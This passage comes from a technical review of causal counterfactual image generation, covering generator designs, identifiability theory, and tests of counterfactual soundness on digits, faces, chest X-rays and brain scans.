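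On Morpho-MNIST, the first version had an average intensity error of 1.8 after a change in thickness, compared with 8.3 for the 2020 model. It succeeded in turning one digit into another 99.5% of the time, compared with 83.2% for the older model. Strengthening the older model's penalty on information in the code raised its success rate to 97.9%, but also its intensity error to 14.1. The hierarchical design also produced sharp brain scans and chest X-rays of 192 by 192 pixels.

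A large code can contain the original attributes. The decoder may then take the original sex from the code instead of using the requested one, even if it follows the attributes correctly when generating images from random codes. To counter this, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues fine-tune the model by generating counterfactuals with random attributes and rewarding it if separate networks can predict those attributes from the image. A constraint prevents the model from getting worse at its original task. On brain scans, fine-tuning raised the AUC for the requested sex from about 0.82 to 0.99.

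That gain may be partly illusory, because the scores came from the same kind of predictors that guided the fine-tuning. A generator can shift a predictor's output towards the target without making a change that a radiologist would recognise. *Causal-Adapter* (2026) reports that hierarchical autoencoders fine-tuned this way produced artefacts on faces. In *Counterfactual contrastive learning*, Roschewitz, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) skipped the fine-tuning to avoid introducing the predictors' biases.

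Roschewitz and colleagues used a hierarchical autoencoder to show how an image would have looked if it had come from another scanner. It generated over a million mammograms in less than seven hours on a single consumer graphics card. The chest X-ray model learned that only one of its two scanners printed text on some images, and it removed the text when switching to the other. A scanner classifier assigned its counterfactuals to the intended scanner 95% of the time. For mammograms, the figure was 80%. Four of the five mammogram scanners each supplied less than 5% of the images, although training oversampled images from rare scanners. The lower figure is a problem for augmentation, which needs good counterfactuals most where real examples are scarce.

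### Adapting pretrained generators

Training an image mechanism from scratch requires many labelled images. Recent methods instead start from a pretrained image generator and train it to respond to the attributes in a causal graph.

Causal-Adapter does this with Stable Diffusion, a public text-to-image diffusion model. All of Stable Diffusion's own weights stay frozen. The method trains a smaller copy of its denoising network, which receives the attributes and sends corrections to the frozen one. It also gives each attribute i a trainable vector c_i, which takes the place of a word in the prompt, and shifts that vector according to the attribute's value y_i:

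v_i = c_i + g_i(y_i)

where g_i is a learned linear function. A further training term pushes the vectors for different attributes apart. A separate causal model computes each attribute from its parents plus a noise term. For abduction, the method runs the diffusion process backwards from the photograph under its actual attributes. It then runs the process forwards from the recovered noise under the new ones.

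On CelebA, Causal-Adapter reconstructed unaltered photographs much better than a hierarchical autoencoder. Its average LPIPS, a measure of visual difference computed with a neural network, was 0.017, compared with 0.122 for the autoencoder (identical images score 0). The paper measures the success of edits by F1, a classifier score that reaches 1 only if there are no missed cases and no false alarms. Causal-Adapter scored higher than the autoencoder for gender (0.999 against 0.949) and beards (0.52 against 0.44), but lower for age (0.59 against 0.65) and baldness (0.59 against 0.61).

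The full method produced a woman with a beard, but without the special word vectors, adding the beard also gave her a man's features. An optional step confines each edit to the region that the network associates with the changed attribute. It made the images more realistic but weakened the edits, lowering the score for baldness from 0.59 to 0.51.

The causal model is separate from the image generator, so researchers can replace its graph without retraining the generator. In the pendulum images described earlier, moving the light should change the shadow's length. The error in that length was 0.051 with the correct graph, 0.104 with a wrong graph and 0.235 with no graph.

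Xing and colleagues adapt generators to new X-ray datasets. Their model, RadCF, uses flow matching on compressed images. They choose what to train based on how the new task differs from the old one.

- If the new task has attributes that the generator doesn't accept, they add inputs for them and train small corrections to the flow's weights. The original weights stay frozen.
- If the new images also come from different scanners, they retrain the autoencoder that compresses the images.
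- If the generator takes written prompts, they replace the prompt with the attributes themselves.

The corrections to the flow have 24 million parameters, compared with 766 million for training the flow from scratch. The autoencoder has another 84 million. When Xing and colleagues moved a model from CheXpert to NIH-14, another collection of chest X-rays, images made with the old autoencoder changed by an LPIPS of 0.092 even when no change was requested. Retraining the autoencoder reduced this to 0.015, but fine-tuning the whole flow instead didn't help (0.106). For a model that stayed on CheXpert, retraining the autoencoder made no real difference.

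Adaptation also needed little data. With 5% of NIH-14, the adapted model switched the view (the direction of the X-ray beam) in 99.3% of cases, compared with 99.8% when adapted on the full collection. A model trained from scratch on the same 5% did so in 68.4%. But changing the view alters the entire image, so this result does not show that 5% would be enough for a change as local as a small effusion.

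The next table compares RadCF with three other mechanisms on chest X-rays, as judged by classifiers. The fourth column gives the share of images that still showed the original effusion status after their sex attribute was changed. The last column gives the LPIPS between an image and its reconstruction.

| Mechanism | Sex changed | Effusion changed | Effusion status kept | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
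| Hierarchical autoencoder | 98.1% | 99.1% | 66.5% | 0.045 |
| Diffusion | 74.3% | 33.8% | 85.4% | 0.032 |
| Flow on pixels | 81.8% | 49.7% | 88.7% | 0.011 |
| RadCF | 96.4% | 65.9% | 80.7% | 0.017 |

The hierarchical autoencoder scored best at making the requested changes, but its images were the least realistic by a wide margin when it changed effusion. A classifier also recognised the patient's original sex in only 77% of those images, compared with 97% for RadCF. The autoencoder may have been altering whatever the classifiers respond to rather than drawing convincing fluid. RadCF balanced these measures best, though it failed to change effusion in a third of cases. Effusion is harder to change than sex because it can occupy a small area, which the generator must alter without disturbing the rest of the image.

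The fourth column matters most for augmentation, because the original diagnosis becomes a wrong label if changing the sex also removes the fluid. Some of RadCF's 19% apparent error rate must come from mistakes by the classifier, but the table doesn't separate these from RadCF's own errors.

Xing and colleagues also tried letting effusion affect the view, as in the example of the patient who has to lie down. When the causal model implied a new view, they succeeded in changing the effusion equally often whether they changed the view or kept it fixed. But the images with a new view were less realistic, and undoing the change restored the original less accurately. Following the graph is therefore harder for the generator, because more of the image has to change.

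Methods that work on photographs may not transfer to medicine. When Xing and colleagues applied the Causal-Adapter design to RadEdit, a text-to-image model for chest X-rays, the combination changed the patient's sex in only 16% of images. Their own method of replacing the prompt reached 55% with the same model, which they suspect is because its simpler connection is easier to train. Both figures are far below RadCF's 96%, so the choice of starting model probably matters more than the choice of adapter.

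### Leaving out the inversion

Inversion recovers noise from an image by running a diffusion model or flow backwards. It is a numerical approximation, and its errors can change the person in the picture. Vishnubhatla and colleagues tried leaving inversion out. They kept the causal model of the attributes, including abduction of the attribute noise, but changed the image with a method borrowed from image editing.

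A flow has a learned velocity V(z, t, c) that depends on the current image z, the noise level t and the attributes c. The inversion-free method starts at the original image and repeats the following steps as the noise level falls.

1. Add random noise to the original image.
2. Make a second noisy copy, shifted by the total change made so far.
3. Compute the velocity of the first copy under the old attributes and of the second under the new attributes.
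4. Move the edited image by the difference between the two velocities, averaged over several draws of the noise.

If the old and new attributes are the same, the two velocities in the inversion-free method are equal and the image stays exactly the same. Inversion with a finite number of steps does not guarantee this. However, the inversion-free method never infers an image noise u, so it does not carry out the image part of Pearl's procedure, and it preserves the individual only by starting from their picture.

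Vishnubhatla and colleagues first compared the methods with and without inversion on CelebA, using a frozen Stable Diffusion model. Both changed apparent age and gender about equally well. Inversion was much better at changing beards (F1 of 0.52 against 0.22) and baldness (0.41 against 0.04), but it altered the rest of the picture far more. For age edits, the LPIPS distance from the original was 0.369 with inversion and 0.078 without. They attribute the score of 0.04 for baldness to its rarity in the generator's pretraining images.

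This trade-off is not inherent to the method. In a smaller model trained from scratch on CelebA, with the same computation per image, the inversion-free method changed all four attributes more successfully and stayed closer to the original for three of them. But that model often produced similar faces for different people, so it is weak evidence about preserving identity. Results for the same kind of generator also vary between papers. The hierarchical autoencoder's F1 for age on CelebA was 0.25 here and 0.65 in the Causal-Adapter paper.

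The second comparison used brain scans from ADNI, a study of ageing and Alzheimer's disease. The task was to enlarge the ventricles without changing the rest of the brain. Vishnubhatla and colleagues aligned all the scans to a standard template so that the ventricles were in roughly the same place. They then learned a separate spatial pattern for each attribute, which specified where the generator should make the change and how large it should be.

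| Result on 273 brain images | With inversion | Without inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the requested enlargement achieved | 82.1% | 46.8% |
| LPIPS after reconstruction only | 0.051 | 0.022 |
| LPIPS after making and undoing the change | 0.435 | 0.047 |
| Unstable images | 15 | 0 |

Both results are a problem for augmentation. Without inversion, the ventricles grew by less than half the requested amount, so using the requested volume as the new label would be wrong. With inversion, undoing the enlargement did not restore the original brain. The better choice depends on how the images will be used. A training set can include images of slightly altered patients as long as the labels are right, but a fairness test needs two images that differ only in the chosen attribute.

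### Missing labels

These methods require every training image to be labelled with its attributes, but hospital records often have gaps. *Semi-Supervised Learning for Deep Causal Generative Models* (Ibrahim, Warr and Kamnitsas, 2024) extَends the hierarchical autoencoder so that it can also train on images with some or all labels missing.

The encoder has an extra output that predicts missing attributes from the image. Training starts with only labelled images, so that these predictions are reasonably accurate before the generator uses them. After that, the generator uses known labels where it has them and predicted ones elsewhere, giving less weight to images whose predicted labels are uncertain. A KL term keeps each prediction close to what the causal model predicts from the attribute's parents.

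The causal graph supplies another training signal. Changing an effect should not change its cause, so the model is penalised if the cause predicted from the new image differs from the original. When a cause is changed, the predicted effect should match the value the causal model computes. On coloured Morpho-MNIST digits with very few labels, these penalties improved the accuracy of digit changes by about 2.2% on average.

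With labels for only 1,000 of the 60,000 digits, the model changed one digit into another almost perfectly. Ibrahim and colleagues then used 50,000 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a collection of hospital records, and kept 10% of the labels. When they changed the patient's sex, a classifier detected the requested sex with an AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.69 for a generator trained only on the labelled images. The AUC rose from 0.55 to 0.70 for effusion and from 0.46 to 0.53 for race, though 0.53 is barely better than guessing. Even with 30% of the labels, the AUC for race reached only about 0.62.

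When only some attributes of the digits were labelled, the model generally learned more about how thickness and intensity vary together from labels for the effect (intensity) than from labels for the cause (thickness). It made little difference whether the labels were concentrated in fully labelled images or scattered across the collection, so a hospital need not discard incomplete records.

The method may be less suitable for fairness work because the KL term favours combinations of attributes that are typical under the causal model. The unusual images that augmentation is meant to supply are therefore the most at risk of a wrong predicted label. Ibrahim and colleagues also assume that the causal graph is correct, and they offer no guarantee for the counterfactuals if it isn't. They reused this generator in 2026 to study augmentation with image edits and causal counterfactuals.

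## Why data alone do not determine an image's counterfactual

Two generators of counterfactual images can match the same data perfectly and still produce different counterfactuals for the same patient, even with unlimited data, a correct causal graph and no hidden confounders.

### Two models that fit the same data

Suppose an "image" consists of just two numbers and has one parent, pa, which is 0 or 1. The noise u is also a pair of numbers, each drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. When pa=0, x = u. Two models disagree about what happens when pa=1:

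Model 1: x = u + (3, 0)

Model 2: x = −u + (3, 0)

The normal distribution is symmetric, so −u has the same distribution as u. Both models therefore produce the same distribution of images for pa=1, centred on (3, 0). A randomised experiment that set pa could not distinguish the models either, since it would measure these same distributions.

For a patient with pa = 0 and x = (1, 0), both models give u = (1, 0). If pa had been 1, x would have been (4, 0) in Model 1 and (2, 0) in Model 2. Suppose pa is sex and the first number in x is the width of the heart. This patient's heart is one standard deviation wider than the average for their sex. If the patient had been of the other sex, their heart would have been wider than that sex's average in Model 1 but narrower in Model 2.

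Suppose a classifier scores patients by how much their heart width exceeds the average for their sex, and this patient's score is 1. Changing the patient's sex leaves the score at 1 in Model 1 but lowers it to −1 in Model 2, so the classifier is counterfactually fair only in Model 1.

A counterfactual is identifiable if every model that fits the data and satisfies the stated assumptions gives the same answer. In *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned SCMs* (structural causal models), Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman (2023) show that the failure in this example is general. Model 2 rotates the noise by a half-turn when pa=1, but any other rotation would also leave the normal distribution unchanged, so the counterfactual of (1, 0) could be any point at a distance of 1 from (3, 0). The same construction works for any mechanism with two or more noise dimensions, unless rotating the noise has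 no effect on the output. The impossibility theorem for disentangled factors relies on a similar rotation, but here the ambiguity remains even though every attribute has a label.

### Keeping everyone's rank

If the outcome is a single number, one extra assumption makes the counterfactual identifiable. *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models* (Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah, 2023) shows that this holds if the noise is independent of the parents and the mechanism is strictly increasing or strictly decreasing in the noise, with the same direction for every value of the parents.

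*Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker, 2025) gives an example that shows why this works. X is uniform between 0 and 1 when pa=0, and between 1 and 2 when pa=1. The table gives three mechanisms that fit these data, with u uniform between 0 and 1. The person in the example has pa=0 and X=0.8.

| Mechanism | Inferred noise | X had pa been 1 |
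|---|---|---|
| X = pa + u | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| X = pa + 1 − u | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| X = u if pa=0, X = 2 − u if pa=1 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The mechanisms pa + u and pa + 1 − u imply different noise values for the person but give the same counterfactual, because both keep the person at the 80th percentile. The mechanism in the last row is increasing in u for pa=0 and decreasing in u for pa=1, so it moves the person from the 80th percentile to the 20th.

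If F_pa(x) is the share of people with parents pa whose value is at most x, the counterfactual under new parents pa* is

x* = F_pa*⁻¹(F_pa(x))

One can estimate both functions from data. The formula preserves rank, so if one person has a higher value than another with the same parents, the first person's counterfactual value is also higher.

This is an assumption about people as well as a mathematical convenience. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues compare it to the assumption in epidemiology that exposure to a risk factor never protects anyone from the disease. They say that whether it is appropriate depends on the case.

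The brightness of the Morpho-MNIST digits satisfies the assumption, because it always increases with its noise term. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman used this case to test a method for measuring ambiguity. They trained one model, then trained a second to fit the data equally well while making its counterfactuals differ as much as possible from the first model's. For brightness, the fit worsened as soon as the counterfactuals began to differ. For an artificial mechanism with two-dimensional noise and a two-dimensional outcome, the second model kept fitting well until the counterfactuals differed by about as much as changing the parent typically changed the outcome. This search can reveal ambiguity, but failing to find any does not prove that the counterfactual is identifiable.

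### Why this does not carry over to images

One chest X-ray can't be greater than another the way one number can, so "increasing" has no obvious meaning for an image. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues left open how to generalise it.

One could impose an order by taking the pixels one at a time, preserving the first pixel's rank, then the second pixel's rank among images with the same first pixel, and so on. The result is unique, but it depends on which pixel comes first. Suppose the two pixels in our image each have mean 0 and variance 1 in both groups, and are independent when pa=0 but have a correlation of 0.6 when pa=1. For the image (1, 0) with pa=0, the counterfactual is (1, 0.6) if we start with the first pixel and (0.8, 0) if we start with the second.

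Requiring the mechanism to be invertible does not determine the counterfactual either. Invertibility guarantees that each model gives a single counterfactual for each person, but two invertible models, such as Models 1 and 2, can still give different ones.

Invertibility can be enough to determine the counterfactual when there is a measured confounder. Suppose the hospital affects both pa and the noise, and the noise at one hospital is centred on (1, 0) instead of (0, 0). Among that hospital's patients with pa=1, Model 1 predicts images centred on (4, 0) and Model 2 predicts images centred on (2, 0), so we can use the data to tell the models apart.

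Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues prove a general version of this result. The measured variable must account for all the dependence between the noise and the parents, and it must change the noise distribution in enough different ways. If the noise has d dimensions, the variable must take at least d + 1 values. With one noise dimension per pixel, an image of 192 by 192 pixels would require 36,865 values, so a list of hospitals would not be enough.

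The method was tested on points from ellipses. The noise determines the ellipse and the parent is an angle, so the task is to draw the whole ellipse after seeing one point. The method had an average error of 1%, while two generative models that ignored the causal structure had errors above 6,500%.

### The gradient of a convex function

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues propose a replacement for "increasing" that works in any number of dimensions and does not depend on the order of the pixels. They require the mechanism to have the form

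f(pa, u) = ∇φ(u; pa)

where φ is a convex function of u, meaning that its graph is bowl-shaped and never bends downwards. The gradient ∇φ lists the slope of φ in each direction. In one dimension, the slope of a convex function never decreases, so the condition reduces to the familiar one.

For pa=1, Model 1 is the gradient of

½(u₁² + u₂²) + 3u₁

because the slopes are u₁ + 3 and u₂. This function is convex. Model 2 is the gradient of −½(u₁² + u₂²) + 3u₁, which is an upside-down bowl. The condition therefore selects Model 1.

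Their formal definition of "monotone" is weaker than this. It requires

(f(u) − f(v)) · (u − v) ≥ 0

for any two noise values u and v. Geometrically, the difference between two outputs may not point more than 90 degrees away from the difference between the two inputs. Model 2 fails because it reverses every difference. But a quarter-turn, x = (3 − u₂, u₁), makes the product exactly zero and passes. It would give our patient the counterfactual (3, 1). An eighth of a turn would pass even if the product had to be positive.

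The gradient condition excludes these rotations. In a gradient, the effect of u₂ on the first output must equal the effect of u₁ on the second, but for the quarter-turn these effects are −1 and 1. Uniqueness therefore depends on the gradient condition as well as the inequality.

The condition comes from optimal transport, the study of the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another. In 1991, Yann Brenier proved that, under fairly general conditions, exactly one map minimizes the average squared distance moved, and that this map is the gradient of a convex function. In our example, Model 1 moves every noise value by 3, so its average squared distance is 9. The average is 13 for the quarter-turn and 17 for Model 2.

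### What the theorem assumes

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues prove that such a mechanism is unique, and so identifies the counterfactual, under these assumptions:

- The noise is independent of the parents, so there are no hidden confounders.
- The noise has as many dimensions as the image.
- For each value of the parents, the possible images fill a bounded convex region, where their probability density stays between two positive limits.
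- The noise has a known distribution, which they take to be uniform.

The assumption about density fits images poorly. A convex region contains the midpoint between any two of its points, so the pixel-by-pixel average of two patients' chest X-rays would also have to be a possible X-ray. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues suggest adding slight noise to the images to smooth the distribution, and say that the strictest conditions are often unnecessary in practice. Brenier's uniqueness result requires weaker assumptions, but without the extra conditions the map may not be invertible.

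Nobody observes the noise, so its distribution is also a choice. For a single number, this choice makes no difference because the counterfactual depends only on rank, but with more dimensions it can change the counterfactual.

Rank preservation is also weaker for images than for single numbers, so it is less clear that no two patients change places. Computing a counterfactual means reversing the gradient map for the old parents and then applying the one for the new parents. Each step turns the difference between two patients by less than 90 degrees, but the two together can turn it by more. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues note that the combined map satisfies the ordinary monotonicity inequality, which rules out these larger turns, only under extra conditions. Their proof uses a weighted version of the inequality.

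They extend the theory to some cases with hidden confounders. One case requires an instrument, a variable that affects the image only through the image's parents and is independent of the noise. Another requires a measured variable that carries the parent's entire effect on the image.

### Testing the method

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues approximate the optimal map using flow matching. Ordinary flow matching pairs noise values with training images at random, whereas their version pairs them within each batch to minimise the total squared distance.

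This pairing fails if a batch mixes images from both groups in our example. The noise values with the largest first number are then paired with images from pa=1, which lie further to the right, so the noise carries information about pa, although the theorem requires the two to be independent. The method therefore fills each batch with images that have the same parents, sorting continuous attributes such as age into narrow bins.

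They repeated the ellipse test with randomly assigned angles, which removes the confounding. The naive pairing had an error of 47%, and their version had an error of 0.76%. An ordinary flow had an error of 2.3% when it used 50 steps per generated point. With two steps, its error was 33.6%, compared with 1.06% for their version, because optimal transport produces straighter paths.

These results show that the method works when its condition holds. The true mechanism in the test is

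x₁ = u₁(2 + sin pa) and x₂ = u₂(2 + cos pa)

which multiplies each noise value by a positive number, so it is the gradient of a convex function by construction. In further tests, they made the noise distribution more complicated or broke the assumptions in the fitted model. None of the tests used a true mechanism that violated the gradient condition.

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues also trained the model on chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. After they changed a patient's race, a classifier detected the requested race with an AUC of 95.3, the same as on real images. Without the optimal pairing, the AUC was 93.1. For effusion, the model did slightly better without the pairing (93.0 against 92.1). They suspect either hidden confounding or a poor approximation of the optimal map, since they could fit only 64 images in a batch.

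They state that such scores are not evidence of identification. Model 2 would pass these tests even if Model 1 were true, because its images for pa=1 have exactly the right distribution and changing pa back restores the original image perfectly.

### Whether nature obeys the condition

The theorem guarantees a unique answer among models that satisfy the gradient condition. If Model 2 is the true model, the method will still return (4, 0), which is wrong, and more data will make that estimate more precise without correcting it.

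Melnychuk, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Partial Counterfactual Identification of Continuous Outcomes with a Curvature Sensitivity Model*, consider the corresponding assumption for single numbers, that the mechanism is monotone, highly unrealistic. Such a mechanism combines everything unobserved into one noise value, but a disease such as cancer has many hidden causes, including genes, diet and exposure to hazards. They prove that if several noise values can affect the outcome and the mechanism only has to be smooth, the data may be consistent with an expected counterfactual anywhere in the range of possible outcomes.

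They suggest reporting an interval instead of a single answer. Their method limits how sharply the curves of equal outcome can bend in the space of noise values. A limit of zero gives the single answer of a monotone model, and looser limits give wider intervals. The limit has to come from outside knowledge. The method handles one continuous outcome and a yes-or-no treatment, not images.

The image theorem allows as many noise values as pixels, so it leaves room for many hidden causes. But it selects a mechanism by squared distance between lists of pixel values, and there is no obvious biological reason why this distance should matter. The counterfactual also depends on the units of measurement. In the example where the two numbers have a correlation of 0.6 when pa=1, the gradient condition with normal noise gives (0.95, 0.32) as the counterfactual of (1, 0). If we record the second number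 in units half as large, repeat the calculation and convert back, we get (0.91, 0.21). This problem doesn't arise with a single measurement, because changing its units doesn't alter a person's rank.

For some attributes, researchers could check the condition against real pairs. For example, a hospital can image the same patient on two scanners. No such check exists for sex or race.

### Running a pretrained generator backwards

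Methods such as Causal-Adapter recover the noise behind a photograph by running a pretrained generator in reverse. Papers often call this step abduction, but Vishnubhatla and colleagues distinguish abduction from inversion.

Abduction infers the noise terms of a structural causal model, whereas inversion only finds an input from which some generator reproduces the image. The two are the same if the generator is the causal model's image mechanism. Otherwise, nothing connects the recovered input to the patient's unobserved characteristics.

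Better numerical accuracy would not fix this. If a pretrained generator worked like Model 2, we could invert it perfectly, recover u = (1, 0), and still get (2, 0) when the true counterfactual was (4, 0). Training optimizes a generator to match the distribution of images, which Models 1 and 2 do equally well. Vishnubhatla and colleagues point out that the optimal-transport condition has to be imposed during training and cannot be added afterwards.

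A generator trained as part of a causal model can perform abduction, but this training does not guarantee a unique counterfactual. The autoencoders that Pawlowski and colleagues introduced in 2020 perform abduction relative to their own model, and another model that fits the data equally well may produce a different counterfactual.

### Working on compressed images

Stable Diffusion and the X-ray model of Xing and colleagues work on compressed images. Compression maps many images to the same code, so these models lack the invertible mechanism between the noise and the full image that the theorem requires.

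If the codes met all the theorem's conditions, it could identify at most the counterfactual code. If sex affects fine lung texture and the code omits that texture, the decoder has to fill it in without a record of this patient's texture.

The squared distance now measures differences between codes, so it depends on how the autoencoder arranged them. Two autoencoders could lead to different counterfactuals for the same X-ray, just as two choices of units did in the example above.

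In practice, researchers may not try to meet the condition at all. Vishnubhatla and colleagues, for example, trained a small CelebA model from scratch on compressed images randomly paired with noise.

### Correcting a population instead of a person

Some goals do not require individual counterfactuals. Dance, Orbanz and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased Counterfactual Generation via Flow Matching from Observations*, correct for measured confounders at the level of the population. In CelebA, blonde hair is more common among women than in the dataset as a whole. Their method learns a flow that turns the distribution of women's photographs into the one that would result if women had the same mix of hair colours as everyone in the dataset:

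P(Y(a)) = ∫ P(Y | X=x, A=a) dP(x)

Here Y is the image, A is sex and X is hair colour. The flow starts from existing photographs, so it can keep most of each picture and change mainly the hair.

The method estimates how images depend on sex and hair colour, and how likely each sex is given hair colour. The result converges to the right distribution if either estimate converges to the truth. Every hair colour must occur in both sexes, and for a causal interpretation, X must include all the confounders.

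Dance and colleagues state that the edited photographs are not counterfactuals of the individual people. Producing such counterfactuals would require assumptions about the same person in two different worlds, which no data can test. Models 1 and 2 have the same population distributions, so using this method does not require choosing between them.

Augmentation may only require images with the right distribution across the population. If the diagnosis is one of the image's parents, Models 1 and 2 both produce the right distribution of images for each combination of sex and diagnosis, so a classifier could learn equally well from either. But the result of a counterfactual fairness test would still depend on which model is true.

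## Testing whether a generated counterfactual is right

Researchers usually have no true image to compare a generated counterfactual with. For example, they can't X-ray a male patient as he would be if he were female. They instead check for properties that every correct counterfactual should have.

### Three tests

Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, derived three tests from axioms that David Galles and Judea Pearl published in 1998. They treat a generator as one function F(x, pa, pa*) that takes an image x, its actual attributes pa and the requested attributes pa*, and returns the counterfactual. The tests don't depend on how F works, so they apply equally to autoencoders and diffusion models.

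- Composition: requesting the attributes that the image already has should return the original. The error is d(x, F(x, pa, pa)), where d is a distance between images.
- Reversibility: changing an attribute and then changing it back should also return the original. The error is d(x, F(F(x, pa, pa*), pa*, pa)).
- Effectiveness: the counterfactual should have the requested attributes. For attribute k, the error is dₖ(paₖ*, Cₖ(F(x, pa, pa*))), where Cₖ reads the attribute from the image and is usually a trained classifier.

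Effectiveness covers the attributes that should stay the same as well as the one that should change. If a counterfactual changes the patient's sex, for example, the classifiers should still predict the same age and diagnosis.

Monteiro and colleagues tried the tests on handwritten digits in random colours and included two deliberately useless generators. One returns its input unchanged. The other is an autoencoder without its encoder, which draws a new digit with the requested attributes and ignores the original.

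| Generator | Composition error | Correct digit after a change | Reversibility error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the input | 0.00 | 10.5% | 0.00 |
| Ignores the input | 19.04 | 97.1% | 19.04 |
| Autoencoder | 5.98 | 98.7% | 7.67 |
| Adversarial network | 4.92 | 94.3% | 9.22 |

A generator that copies its input scores perfectly on composition and reversibility. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) also notes this, and concludes that the tests can't identify the best generator unless one beats the others on all three. Repeating a test can also reveal damage that builds up gradually. After ten rounds of the composition test, in which nothing is changed, the autoencoder's error had grown from 5.98 to 17.36, close to the error of the generator that ignores the image.

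Real generators can come close to copying their input too. When Xing and colleagues changed patients' ages in chest X-rays, a hierarchical autoencoder had the lowest reversibility error of four methods, at 0.000. It also missed the requested age by 22.5 years on average, the worst of the four.

Some models let the user choose between preserving the image and changing it. Monteiro and colleagues used a hierarchical autoencoder with 42 layers of codes to change smiles in CelebA photographs. Keeping the codes inferred from the photograph in only eight layers, rather than all 42, raised the F1 score for the smile from 0.85 to 0.93, but it also raised the composition error from 3.7 to 20.9.

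Even a perfect generator can fail a test of reversibility. If it removes a person's glasses, the edited photograph contains no record of the frames, so the generator may add different frames when it reverses the edit. A generator that does restore the original frames must have left some trace of them in the edited photograph.

Passing all three tests would not prove that a counterfactual is right. Galles and Pearl showed that the axioms hold in every causal model, and Joseph Halpern showed that they are complete, meaning that together they characterise the counterfactuals of causal models. A generator that satisfied them exactly would therefore behave like some causal model, but possibly the wrong one. Models 1 and 2, which model heart width and fit the same data, would both pass, but they give different counterfactuals for the same patient's heart.

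### When the classifier shares the generator's bias

Effectiveness scores depend on the accuracy of the classifier used to detect the attributes. A classifier trained on the same data as the generator may have learned the same mistake. In the skewed CheXpert sample, where 95% of the women and 5% of the men had fluid in the chest, a generator might turn a woman into a man partly by removing the fluid. A sex classifier trained on that sample could treat the missing fluid as evidence of a man, and the change would then be scored as a success.

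Monteiro and colleagues reproduced this problem by giving each digit its own typical colour. An autoencoder trained on these images shifted the colour when it changed the digit. The average colour error was 10.7% of the full range, compared with 1.3% after training on random colours. The test could detect this because its classifiers were trained on randomly coloured digits, but a hospital has no equivalent set of patients to train on.

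They then trained the scoring classifiers on biased data in which 1% of the digits had random colours. Accuracy at recognising digits fell from 99.2% to 90.7%. Resampling the training data to make digit and colour independent raised it to 96.7%, but this only works if the data contain some exceptions to the correlation. The weaker classifiers still ranked the generators in almost the same order, so a biased classifier may be good enough to choose between methods even if its absolute scores are wrong.

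The danger is greater when developers use classifiers both to train a generator and to score it. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned their hierarchical autoencoder this way, and it changed effusion in 99.1% of cases according to their own classifiers. But those classifiers had an AUC of only 0.81 to 0.86 on real X-rays, so they must make many more mistakes on real images than on generated ones. That suggests the generator was exaggerating the signs the classifiers rely on.

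Xing and colleagues also rescored the images with six publicly available effusion detectors. Success rates fell to between 63% and 77% for the autoencoder, and from 66% to between 32% and 47% for their own model, RadCF. Some of the drop is due to the detectors, which found only 68% to 88% of effusions in real X-rays. All six ranked the methods in nearly the same order, with the fine-tuned autoencoder first, although its effusion images were the least realistic in the main comparison. Agreement between classifiers is therefore limited evidence that a counterfactual is right, because they may all respond to the same exaggerated signs.

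Morpho-MNIST avoids this problem by measuring properties such as stroke thickness directly from the pixels, so training data cannot bias the measurement. Researchers can also define the equations that generate the images and compare each generated counterfactual with the true one, as Pawlowski and colleagues did. That comparison can distinguish Model 1 from Model 2, which none of the three tests can do. But recognising which digit an image shows still requires a classifier, because no similar formula exists for it. Success on digits also does not establish that a method works on X-rays.

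### Scores since 2024

Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation*, compared plain autoencoders, hierarchical autoencoders and adversarial networks on Morpho-MNIST, CelebA and brain scans from ADNI. They left out reversibility because some changes cannot be undone, and added tests of realism and minimality. Realism compares the overall statistics of generated and real images using FID (lower is better). Minimality checks that the counterfactual has moved away from the original class but is still closer to it than an unrelated image of the new class would be.

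The hierarchical autoencoder did best on most tests. It changed one digit into another 97.2% of the time, compared with 77.5% for the plain autoencoder and 45.1% for the adversarial network. Its composition error on brain scans, measured by LPIPS, was 0.10, compared with 0.31 and 0.27 for the other two. On faces with four causally related attributes, the adversarial network produced more realistic images (FID of 27.9 against 35.7) but altered people's features and the background.

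Some measurements were less informative. In the simpler face experiment, average pixel differences were between 115 and 129 for all three methods, although the hierarchical autoencoder preserved the photographs much better by LPIPS. Minimality scores on the brain scans ranged only from 0.347 to 0.353. Melistas and colleagues used trained networks to estimate even the thickness and intensity of the Morpho-MNIST digits, rather than measuring them directly. On CelebA, they had to fine-tune the hierarchical autoencoder using classifiers because its images had not reflected the requested attributes.

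Later papers adopted much of this protocol, and *Causal-Adapter* reports the same four tests. The table gives F1 scores for changing each attribute in CelebA. The last two rows show what a generator would score if it copied the photograph and what it would score if it drew a new face with the requested attributes.

| Method | Scored by | Age | Gender | Beard | Baldness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
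| Autoencoder | Melistas and colleagues | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Adversarial network | Melistas and colleagues | 0.41 | 0.98 | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| Hierarchical autoencoder | Melistas and colleagues | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Hierarchical autoencoder | Vishnubhatla and colleagues | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| Causal-Adapter | Vishnubhatla and colleagues | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 with inversion | Vishnubhatla and colleagues | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
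| Copy of the photograph | Vishnubhatla and colleagues | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| New face | Vishnubhatla and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.70 |

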